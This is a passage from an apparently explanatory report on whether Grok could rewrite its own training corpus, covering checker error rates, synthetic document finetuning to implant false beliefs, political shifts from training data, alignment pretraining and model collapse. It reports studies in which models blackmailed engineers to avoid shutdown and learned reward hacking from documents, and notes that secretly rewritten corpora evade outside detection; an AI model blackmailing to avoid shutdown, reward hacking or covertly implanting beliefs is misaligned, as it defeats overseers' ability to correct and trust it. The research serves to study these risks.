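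Two articles can also contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a French nobleman who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title to the year of his birth. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. At least one statement in each contradiction must be wrong, but the model still has to work out which.

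A model can sometimes find and correct an error by calculation. The article on Ulfcytel, an Anglo-Saxon commander, gave a distance as 5 miles or 10 kilometres, and ChatGPT needed only the conversion rate to work out that it should be 8 kilometres.

Most facts in an encyclopedia can't be worked out by reasoning alone. The wrong opening year for the invented Halvern mill, 1874, is plausible, so Grok could reason about the page for hours without finding the error. Even if it flagged the date, reasoning wouldn't reveal that the right year was 1847. The missing fire is even harder to recover, because extra computing power won't help if the only record of it is on paper in a local archive.

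Grok would therefore need to look for evidence. ChatGPT did this for a claim that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946 and found a tourist-board page about a road begun in the early 1800s. Bayer then checked the book the Wikipedia article cited. The book said the peninsula had no roads for vehicles until 1946, but a Wikipedia editor had left out "for vehicles".

Without outside evidence, Grok could still overrule a page that conflicts with what it learned in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models' recall of facts with 2,104 questions that have answers in Wikipedia and that five other models had all failed. Grok 4 answered 58.6% correctly from memory, and 36% of the answers it attempted were wrong. On a different set of questions, for which it could search the web, it scored 75.3%.

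The memory questions were hard by design, and newer models do better. But Wikipedia had these facts right, so Grok 4 would have introduced errors if it had relied on its memory instead of the page.

### Errors the model has already learned

Grok was trained on the kind of corpus that Musk wants it to correct. If thousands of pages repeat a myth, Grok has probably learned it, and a web search may return some of the same pages as evidence for it.

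In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied what models learn from contradictory text by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

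When the errors in its training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters chose the correct maths solution in 59.0% of comparisons. When all the errors of a type followed one consistent false rule, it did so in 48.8%, no better than chance. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same difference. Krestnikov also changed Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by turning every "France" into "Japan", and the models again chose the original no more often than the altered version. When the false maths rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, models chose it in 72% of comparisons.

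These models are much smaller than Grok, but the distinction between inconsistent and consistent errors is useful. Typing mistakes and misremembered dates tend to differ from page to page, while a popular myth or an error copied from a standard reference book is the same everywhere. Musk believes that established sources share a political bias. If he is right, the resulting errors would be consistent, which is the kind a model trained on those sources is least likely to recognise.

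*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour the claims in formal text with few spelling mistakes. A model may therefore favour a well-written falsehood over a true statement in a badly spelled forum post.

Supporters of the plan can reply that a model can catch the many errors that conflict with better-supported text. Krestnikov's results partly support this. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different wrong ones, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the time, although only 20% of the solutions were correct. A rewriting model can also search, compare dates and give a company register more weight than a travel blog.

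A model can even detect an error that a respectable source supports. Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt said that People magazine had ranked him second in its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive, and cited a HuffPost article that supports this. ChatGPT flagged the claim as wrong on the grounds that People names one winner and does not number the rest. Bayer thought ChatGPT was probably right. A model trained on a flawed corpus can therefore correct some of the corpus's errors, but it also needs to avoid changing too many true statements.

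### How many corrections have to be right?

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 statements, of which 20 are false. It corrects 80% of the false ones, leaving 4. It also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 true statements, which adds about 29 errors. The text now has about 33 errors instead of 20.

The general rule needs three quantities:

- *p* is the share of statements that are false
- *r* is the share of those errors that the checker catches and repairs, also called its recall
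- *f* is the share of true statements that it wrongly changes, its false-alarm rate

Out of every statement checked, the checker repairs a share *r* × *p* and spoils a share *f* × (1 − *p*). The number of errors falls only if the first is larger than the second, which means that

*f* < *r* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the example, the break-even rate is 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.6%. It depends heavily on how many errors the text had to begin with:

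| False statements in the source | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate, if the checker repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 8.9% |

A checker that improves a gossip forum could therefore damage a good encyclopedia. This is a problem for a plan that covers every kind of text, and suggests Grok should change some sources much less readily than others.

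A checker reduces errors only if its precision, the share of its corrections that are justified, is above 50%. In the example, precision is 16 out of about 45, or 35%.

The calculation assumes that the checker replaces every error it catches with a true statement. If a quarter of those replacements were false, the break-even rate would fall from 1.6% to 1.2%. Deleting doubtful statements would be safer in one respect, because a false alarm would remove a fact without adding a falsehood, but it would also shrink the corpus.

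xAI could reduce false alarms by letting Grok change only what it is very sure about. If a cautious checker repaired 40% of the errors and spoiled just 0.2% of the true statements, it would repair 8 and spoil 2, so the 1,000 statements would end up with 14 errors. That is a real improvement, although 12 of the original 20 errors would still be there.

### What automated checkers achieve

Two tests on Wikipedia and two on scientific papers give some idea of how current checkers compare with the 50% line. Semnani and colleagues ran their system, CLAIRE, on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts and reviewed what it flagged. Bayer personally checked ChatGPT's reports on Wikipedia. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers. Human researchers examined its reports on 60 papers and measured its recall separately by planting 90 errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review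 with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Google's system on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with known mistakes in equations or proofs.

| Text and checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia facts, CLAIRE | 52% (23 of 44) | – |
| 31 featured Wikipedia articles, ChatGPT | 68% (38 of 56) | – |
| AI papers, AI checker | 83.2% (263 of 316) | 60.0% |
| Mathematics and computer science papers, Google's tool | – | 89.7% |

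CLAIRE only just passes, with 23 justified flags and 21 false alarms. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other 677 facts, about the same rate as in the 1,000-statement example, but justified flags outnumbered false alarms because Wikipedia had more errors than the example assumed. However, a justified flag only meant that two facts contradicted each other, so the flagged fact could be the correct one. If it was correct in half of those cases, changing all 44 flagged facts would repair 11 or 12 and spoil about 32.

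Semnani and colleagues designed CLAIRE to help human editors, who found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it. Many of its false alarms came from misunderstanding the context. It confused people or places with the same name, as Grok did with the two Bill Adairs, and treated rounded numbers, translated titles and facts from different years as contradictions. The tests used GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and early 2025, so a newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

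ChatGPT did better in Bayer's experiment, where it correctly identified at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles. It reported only about two errors per article, even though the prompt practically required it to report an error whether or not there was one. If the articles averaged 300 statements, its 18 unconfirmed reports would be a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, but nobody knows how many errors it missed.

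Bayer wrote the corrections instead of accepting ChatGPT's. This mattered in the article on the British fourpence coin, where ChatGPT correctly spotted a false statement but cited a source that did not support its new wording.

The checker for AI papers has the highest precision, partly because the 60 papers contained at least 263 errors, an average of more than four each, though the human reviewers considered only 86 substantial. Google's tool caught 26 of 29 known errors, while a single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the rest of the system, caught just over half. High recall alone does not put a checker above the break-even point, since a checker that flags almost everything would also have high recall.

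These tests mostly measure whether a model can find errors. A rewriter also has to write new statements. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get those wrong. They asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and required them to cite sources. Outside coding, they counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not support it.

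Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Most of the remaining failures involved real sources that did not support the claim. Search did not help GPT-5.2 with legal questions.

These rates are much higher than they would be on a typical page, because Fan and colleagues chose questions that models find hard. On an older test about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models got around 1% of claims wrong, even without search. Models have also improved since *HalluHard* came out in February 2026.

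The tests are not precise enough to answer this question. Fan and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. With that much disagreement about the right answer, a test can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

Scores can also hide the errors that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims in Japanese, taken from answers to questions about misleading social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual test, found that models made more mistakes on factual statements than on opinions.

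### How Grok does

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a test on real users' questions, in which a fast version of the model searched the web and answered without extended reasoning. xAI then counted the share of individual claims that contained an error. It fell to 4.22%, from 12.09% for an earlier fast model, according to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*. On a public test of biographies, it was 2.97%.

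If Grok rewrote a page from scratch and got 4.22% of its claims wrong, the new page would be less accurate than a source with 2% errors. This is not a forecast, because a slower version with reasoning should do better and a rewriter can keep sentences that are already correct. But an error rate that is good for a chatbot can be too high for a model used to correct sources.

A model that corrects its sources also has to recognize when to leave a statement alone. The closest measure of this is the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than answering partially or declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, declines 25 and gets 5 wrong has a hallucination rate of 5 in 30, or 17%.

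Grok 4.20 scored 17% on an earlier version of the test in spring 2026, the best result at the time, according to Artificial Analysis. Two Gemini 4 models now lead with 4%, though the questions have changed. Grok's result is encouraging for the plan, because a model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer should mark fewer correct statements as wrong.

But on X, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the 24,439 posts in *Fact-check?* (2026), all of which users had asked it to check. It judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed. The posts it judged mixed resemble the half-truths that Musk wants Grok to correct. The researchers gave a sample of these to Perplexity, another AI service. Of the 167 claims it could resolve, Perplexity judged 100 accurate. If Perplexity was right, a Grok that rewrote every statement it considered half-true would change many that needed no correction.

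Another study of Grok on X, *@Grok Is This True?*, compared its verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts from 2025. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better and were not significantly different from the humans. Posts that people ask Grok to check are more doubtful than ordinary text, so these percentages can't be used as error rates for a whole corpus.

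None of these tests measures how often Grok marks correct statements as wrong when it corrects long texts, and the plan depends on that rate. xAI could measure it by having Grok correct pages that experts had already checked line by line.

### Where correction is most and least promising

Mathematics and code are the best candidates for correction by a model, because a program can often confirm a correction by recalculating a sum, checking a formal proof or running the code, without relying on anyone's account. In *To Err Is Human*, the checker caught 66.7% of the planted errors in formulas and 55.9% of those in prose. Semnani and colleagues found fewer contradictions in Wikipedia's mathematics articles than in its history articles, so there is less to repair and the false-alarm rate must be lower, but running the calculation can keep it low enough.

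Checking well-sourced facts is also promising, provided that Grok finds the good sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that reasoning and web search were not enough for checking political claims. The models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Giving them high-quality, human-selected evidence helped most. This suggests that the corpus plan should include a library of registers, statistics and reference works for Grok to consult before it searches the open web.

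Recent events are much riskier, because early reports conflict and reliable accounts may not exist yet. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reported that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers to users who asked it to check claims during the June 2025 war. Waiting a few months would help with new events. For old pages, a rewriter would have to judge each claim as of a stated date, as Niwa and colleagues did. Otherwise it might "correct" a 1910 article that accurately described a mill as the town's largest employer.

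Evidence is often lacking for claims about obscure people and places. Saeed and Razniewski also checked 20,092 claims from articles that models had written from memory. The share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94.0% to 56.0% as they moved from central subjects to remote ones. The evidence refuted less than 2% throughout, and the remaining claims were impossible to check.

Models are also prone to guess about obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the work was invented. The researchers suspect that training data contains just enough about a real but obscure work for a model to attempt an answer.

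Statements that rest on a single source are the hardest to check. Failing to find confirmation is not evidence that a statement is false, and deleting it could remove the only record. If the Halvern company register were lost and only the web page survived, Grok would have no good reason to change the page's year, 1874, and the error would remain.

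## Can a rewritten corpus change a model's values?

Musk seems to have wanted a corrected corpus to change Grok's outlook as well as its facts. People use "values" to mean several things. A model's factual beliefs are the claims it treats as true, such as "union wage demands closed the Halvern mill" (an invented example). Its political positions are its answers to questions such as whether unions do more harm than good. Its conduct as an assistant includes whether it mentions evidence against its answer. Its goals are the outcomes it works towards over many steps, including when nobody is checking.

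A corpus could shift one of these four without changing the others. A model might learn that wage demands closed the mill without turning against unions, and a model with firm opinions about unions might still describe both sides fairly. Researchers have influenced each by changing training text, but no known published experiment has pretrained a model on a whole corpus corrected by another model.

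### Adding and removing facts

The most detailed tests of implanted facts use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which Anthropic researchers described in a 2025 blog post. A model writes thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a finished assistant with 70 billion parameters. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

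The researchers tested whether the model would merely repeat a claim or treat it like the rest of its knowledge. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained with SDF used most of the false claims in such tasks. They usually stuck to the claims even when they were warned in a prompt that they had just been finetuned on something false, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. Putting the claim in a system prompt worked about as well in ordinary tasks, but models often abandoned it when challenged.

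SDF worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a claim explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures.

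Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened a model's belief in the most absurd claims but hardly affected its belief in more plausible ones. If the same is true of ordinary errors, xAI could not rely on attaching correction notes to bad pages and would have to change the pages themselves, as Musk proposed.

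Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, and models usually began to believe a claim after training on 1 to 5 million tokens. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, across sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters. But the researchers used models that had already gone through post-training, so the results don't show whether a belief learned in pretraining would survive post-training.

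To keep a model from learning something at all, developers have to remove the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not harm the models' general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on a biology test that scored each possible answer separately, which kept them from comparing the options.

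The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology, over ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards but did not restore the knowledge the filter had kept out. The researchers did not give the models the usual post-training that produces an assistant.

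In an experiment closer to factual rewriting, O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents with false content, subtly in one version and blatantly in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This brought no clear benefit beyond filtering. Training filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on real biology questions, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary helped them guess.

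The researchers suspected that rewriting each document separately had not produced a coherent set of false beliefs. In SDF, by contrast, all the documents for a claim draw on one shared description of a world in which the claim is true. Mistakes that Grok made page by page would have the same problem as the separate rewrites, because they would often contradict one another. Accurate corrections are more consistent, since two pages corrected separately will agree on the mill's opening year if both corrections are right.

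### Political positions

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful experiment on partisan training text, using models that are now very old, and reported it in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. They then measured the models' responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass test, which gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

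Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The most striking shift was RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, from conservative to liberal, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes. Neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 was a chat assistant, so the shifts were not tested against post-training.

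Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. Those previously trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and those previously trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. A political shift in a model can therefore change which statements it marks as false. This matters for Musk's plan if a retrained Grok is to correct the next corpus.

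The closest test of Musk's plan so far used text written by Grok. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) selected 52,304 political subjects with articles in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They trained one copy of each of two Qwen3 models on the Wikipedia articles and another copy on the Grokipedia articles. Training was a single pass of roughly 170 million tokens, about one sixty-thousandth of the corpus for Grok 4.5.

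Simulated users with different politics argued with each model for five turns, and other models judged whether its final reply accepted the user's argument. The models were not asked for their own opinions. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The table gives the difference in acceptance rates in percentage points, after statistical adjustment. A positive number means the model accepted left-wing users' arguments more often.

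| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Neither of the last two figures differs reliably from zero, so training on Grokipedia removed the models' preference for left-wing users without clearly creating the opposite preference. In the smaller model, the unadjusted rates did favour right-wing users, especially those with radical-right views. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, which suggests that any encyclopedia would have produced part of the change. The fairest measure of Grokipedia's own effect is the difference between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia results, which was 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger.

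Musk's supporters could reasonably call this the removal of a bias. If the two sides' arguments were equally good, a fair model should accept them equally often. Annotators looked for comparable quality, but that is hard to judge across political traditions. A gap can also close because a model accepts fewer arguments from both sides, and the differences and relative rates that Elbouanani and colleagues report for these models don't rule that out.

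The experiment also suggests that changing the wording, emphasis and choice of sources may be enough to shift a model's politics, even if nearly every sentence is accurate. Hadad and colleagues had found that Wikipedia and Grokipedia largely agree on who did what to whom in political articles and differ more in evaluative language. But nobody has yet separated the effect of wording, emphasis and sources from the effect of the facts Grok changed.

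Both Qwen3 models were tested straight after this training, so later post-training might have weakened the effect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that political leanings persist. It found a strong correlation between the political stances of open models and those in their training data. The correlation was already present in most base models and remained after post-training. This doesn't show that the data caused the leanings, but it is consistent with the experiments that changed the data.

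Post-training can also hide a leaning. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The finished model gave consistently balanced answers, but it retained the pattern that distinguished the two political parties in the base model. Post-training had mostly stopped this pattern from affecting the output, but partisan answers could return when a conversation revealed the user's party. This gives some support to Musk's complaint that he could not use instructions to fix what came from the base model. It also means a slant from a rewritten corpus could go unnoticed in ordinary tests and show up in conversations with partisan users.

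*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shifts were weaker on test questions further in meaning from those conversations, though they still affected a task that measured gender bias. Corrections confined to articles on US politics might therefore change a model's general outlook less than the same slant spread across history, religion and biography.

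### The assistant's conduct

Developers usually teach a model how to behave in post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether the base model has already learned something about how to behave from what people write about AI. They credit earlier researchers, including Korbak and colleagues (2023), with building human preferences into pretraining. Their own experiment changed only the text about AI systems.

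The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

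The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one the researchers considered contrary to its developers' intentions.

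| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The first column needs some caution because the researchers wrote the added documents around its questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents for each. The second column is better evidence. No document covered its questions, yet the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs improved just as much.

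Much of the effect survived post-training, which was the same for all four models and used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Examples of bad behaviour spread throughout pretraining did no lasting harm. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour clearly enough for post-training to discourage it.

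The documents also worked when the researchers added them late. In one version, the model read 500 million tokens of them, about 0.1% of all the text it saw, in the last 1% of base training. After post-training it made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. Examples of bad behaviour added late could also leave a model more misaligned, even after post-training. A company that wants to change how its assistant behaves can therefore get most of the benefit without rewriting the rest of the corpus. The models that read about well-behaved AIs scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general tests, but each version was trained only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

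Documents can affect a model's behavior even if they contain no examples to copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The models reward hacked more or less often depending on what the documents claimed. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

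These results matter for a rewritten corpus because it would include pages about AI, including Grok. A later Grok can learn about itself from reports that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. If the rewriting model treated such reports as media propaganda and toned them down, it could change the next model's conduct without anyone planning it. The direction of that change is hard to predict, since removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, and the lasting effect of bad examples depended on when in training the model read them.

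### The goals it acts on

Goals are the hardest of the four to test. The models that Tice and colleagues trained chose between two written descriptions of an action and were too weak to carry out long tasks. A model can pick the right answer about its successor because it has learned what a good AI would say, so its answer doesn't show what it would do if it were building one.

Tests in which models act on their own come closer to measuring values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas at work. Some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. This behaviour, called agentic misalignment, is still only a pattern of behaviour, but it looks more like the pursuit of a goal than an answer to a multiple-choice question does.

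Training documents can reduce this behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches a model how to behave. During this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents about its spec, the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. Agentic misalignment fell substantially. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could also end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents described. The documents seem to have influenced how each model interpreted the later examples.

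That is the strongest reason to expect earlier text to affect a model's goals as well as its knowledge. But those documents explained what the model should value. Corrected pages about cotton mills and elections contain no such instructions, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could acquire new goals from pages like these.

### What the unchanged text gives away

Removing a fact from a corpus is harder than deleting the sentences that state it. Suppose Grok deleted every mention of the 1929 fire at the Halvern mill. An insurer's accounts might still record a large payment to the mill that year, and a fireman's obituary might mention the night he spent there. A model that learned both could infer the fire. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing whole documents on a subject, deliberately removing too many rather than too few.

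Even then, a model can recover the fact with a search tool. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A Grok trained on corrected pages would still find the uncorrected ones on the web, and would have to choose between the two versions during a conversation.

Adding a false claim causes the opposite problem, because the rest of the corpus contradicts the claim's consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the planets would not move as astronomy books describe. For each of their claims, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description that explained away such conflicts, but it could not cover everything a model knows about physics.

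In principle, rewriting the whole corpus would remove these clashes, because every astronomy book would contain the new law and orbits consistent with it. Slocum and colleagues treat pretraining on an edited corpus as the natural way to change what a model knows, and SDF as only an imitation of it. Their models tended to bring up an implanted claim in unrelated conversations. This is less likely to happen if the claim appears only in texts where it is relevant.

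But the rewriter would have to find every page that states or implies a claim, and change them all consistently. SDF avoids this by adding 20 million tokens about one claim and leaving the contrary evidence in place. SDF would be far cheaper than rewriting for a handful of important facts, but impractical for millions of small corrections. At $80 each, a million claims would cost $80 million and add 20 trillion tokens, more than many whole corpora contain.

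Political interpretations are probably much easier to implant in a model than false physics. The claim that wage demands closed the mill and the claim that falling exports closed it both fit the wage records, the closing date and most of what a model knows about the cotton trade. If plausible claims are the easiest to implant, a rewriter could shift a model's view of a disputed cause more easily than its view of a settled fact. However, Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims and leave larger belief systems and beliefs about right and wrong to later work.

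### Training data, post-training and system prompts

A company that wants to change a model's outlook can also use post-training or a system prompt. The three methods differ in ways that matter both to the company and to anyone trying to check what it has done:

| | System prompt | Post-training | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | A fraction of the cost of a new model | A new base model, plus any rewriting |
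| Precision | Can name a topic, but may have side effects | Good for manners and chosen opinions | Good for broad tendencies, poor for single claims |
| Durability | Ends when someone edits the prompt | Later training can undo it | Can survive post-training |
| Visibility to outsiders | High if the company publishes the prompt | Low | Very low |

System prompts can change a model's politics a lot. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open models on political questions while they played characters drawn from 200,000 invented descriptions. Their answers shifted with the character, and the larger models shifted more. Grok's politics also shifted in July 2025 after a change to its instructions alone. If a company only wants different answers to a list of political questions, changing the system prompt would be much cheaper than rewriting the corpus.

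Post-training is a better choice if the new behaviour has to hold without instructions. It can teach a model to stop hedging, or to treat a particular source with suspicion, from a set of examples that people can read and revise. But it may cover up what the base model learned, as Tam found with partisanship. Changing the pretraining data addresses the source of the problem, but mistakes in the data are harder to fix. A company can correct a bad prompt in minutes, while retraining a bad base model might take months.

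The computing power needed depends on how much of the corpus changes. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their models. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 400 times as many operations, or roughly 8 million GPU-hours, not counting the rewriting itself. Elbouanani and colleagues, who trained existing models on encyclopedia articles, needed only four GPUs. Adding documents near the end of base training would take an amount of computing between these extremes, and seems the most practical option for a company that wants an effect strong enough to survive post-training.

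Changes to a secret corpus are also the hardest for outsiders to detect, although synthetic document finetuning sometimes leaves clues. Slocum and colleagues found that models often revealed an implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, partly because the synthetic documents used unusually many words expressing surprise. A corpus rewritten in the even tone of an encyclopedia would give investigators fewer such clues and would contain no single odd claim for them to find.

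### How far the results carry over to Grok

The largest models these researchers pretrained from scratch had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Grok 4.5's base model has more than 200 times as many parameters, and its corpus is at least 18 times as large. It isn't clear whether the effects grow or shrink with size. Implanted facts held at least as well in larger models, but Grokipedia changed the 32-billion-parameter model less than the 8-billion one, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

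Post-training is another reason for caution. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on example conversations and pairs of answers, but did not use the long reinforcement learning that companies such as SpaceXAI now use to teach models to reason and carry out tasks. That extra training could further weaken what a model learned in pretraining. It could also strengthen a tendency the base model already had, if the rewarded answers happen to agree with it.

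Most of the experiments also differed from Musk's plan by adding or removing documents on one subject, with a single message. A corrected corpus would contain millions of unrelated changes to dates, measurements and football results, along with the political ones. Political changes that leaned in different directions might largely cancel out. But if they leaned the same way across many subjects, the Grokipedia experiment suggests that the base model would probably shift the same way, even though most of its facts stayed the same.

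A consistently slanted rewrite could plausibly shift Grok's political views and leave traces that post-training would not fully remove. The evidence that it would change Grok's goals is much weaker, because the documents that influenced goal-like behaviour were about how an AI should act. The effect on Grok's beliefs about a single fact would depend on whether Grok corrected every page relevant to that fact.

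The company could learn more by training two models, which could be much smaller than Grok, one on original pages and one on corrected pages, and comparing them. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens of text. Rewriting that much with a 70-billion-parameter model, at the speed of the earlier rephrasing project, would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, not counting any search for evidence. The two training runs would take about another 40,000. Together, the rewriting and training would take a little over two days on 10,000 chips.

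## What else does a model pick up from text written by its predecessor?

If SpaceXAI retrains Grok on text that Grok has rewritten, the new model may learn more than the corrected facts. Training on model-written text can narrow a model's knowledge and writing style, and repeating this over several generations can lead to model collapse. A model can also pick up preferences or bad behavior from the model that wrote its training text, even when the text looks harmless.

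### How repeated copying loses variety

The simplest case of model collapse uses a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes quantities such as people's heights. Someone draws *n* numbers at random from the curve, uses their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) to define a new curve, then repeats the process with the new curve. Each curve stands for a model, and each set of numbers stands for the corpus the next model trains on.

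The *n* numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance comes out a little too small on average. Each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), so after *k* rounds:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

With an *n* of 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The mean has also drifted, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance), because every sample is slightly off-centre and the next round doesn't correct it. In a corpus, the shrinking variance would correspond to lost variety and the drifting mean to accumulated errors.

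Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But the curve still collapses, because in any single run the variance eventually goes to zero. The average over many runs stays constant only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) proves this.

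The process can be very slow, however. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also studied how quickly a word disappears when each model learns only word frequencies from the previous model's output. Once a word is missing from one round's text, no later model can recover it. Their formula gives these chances that a word is still in use:

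| Appearances in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
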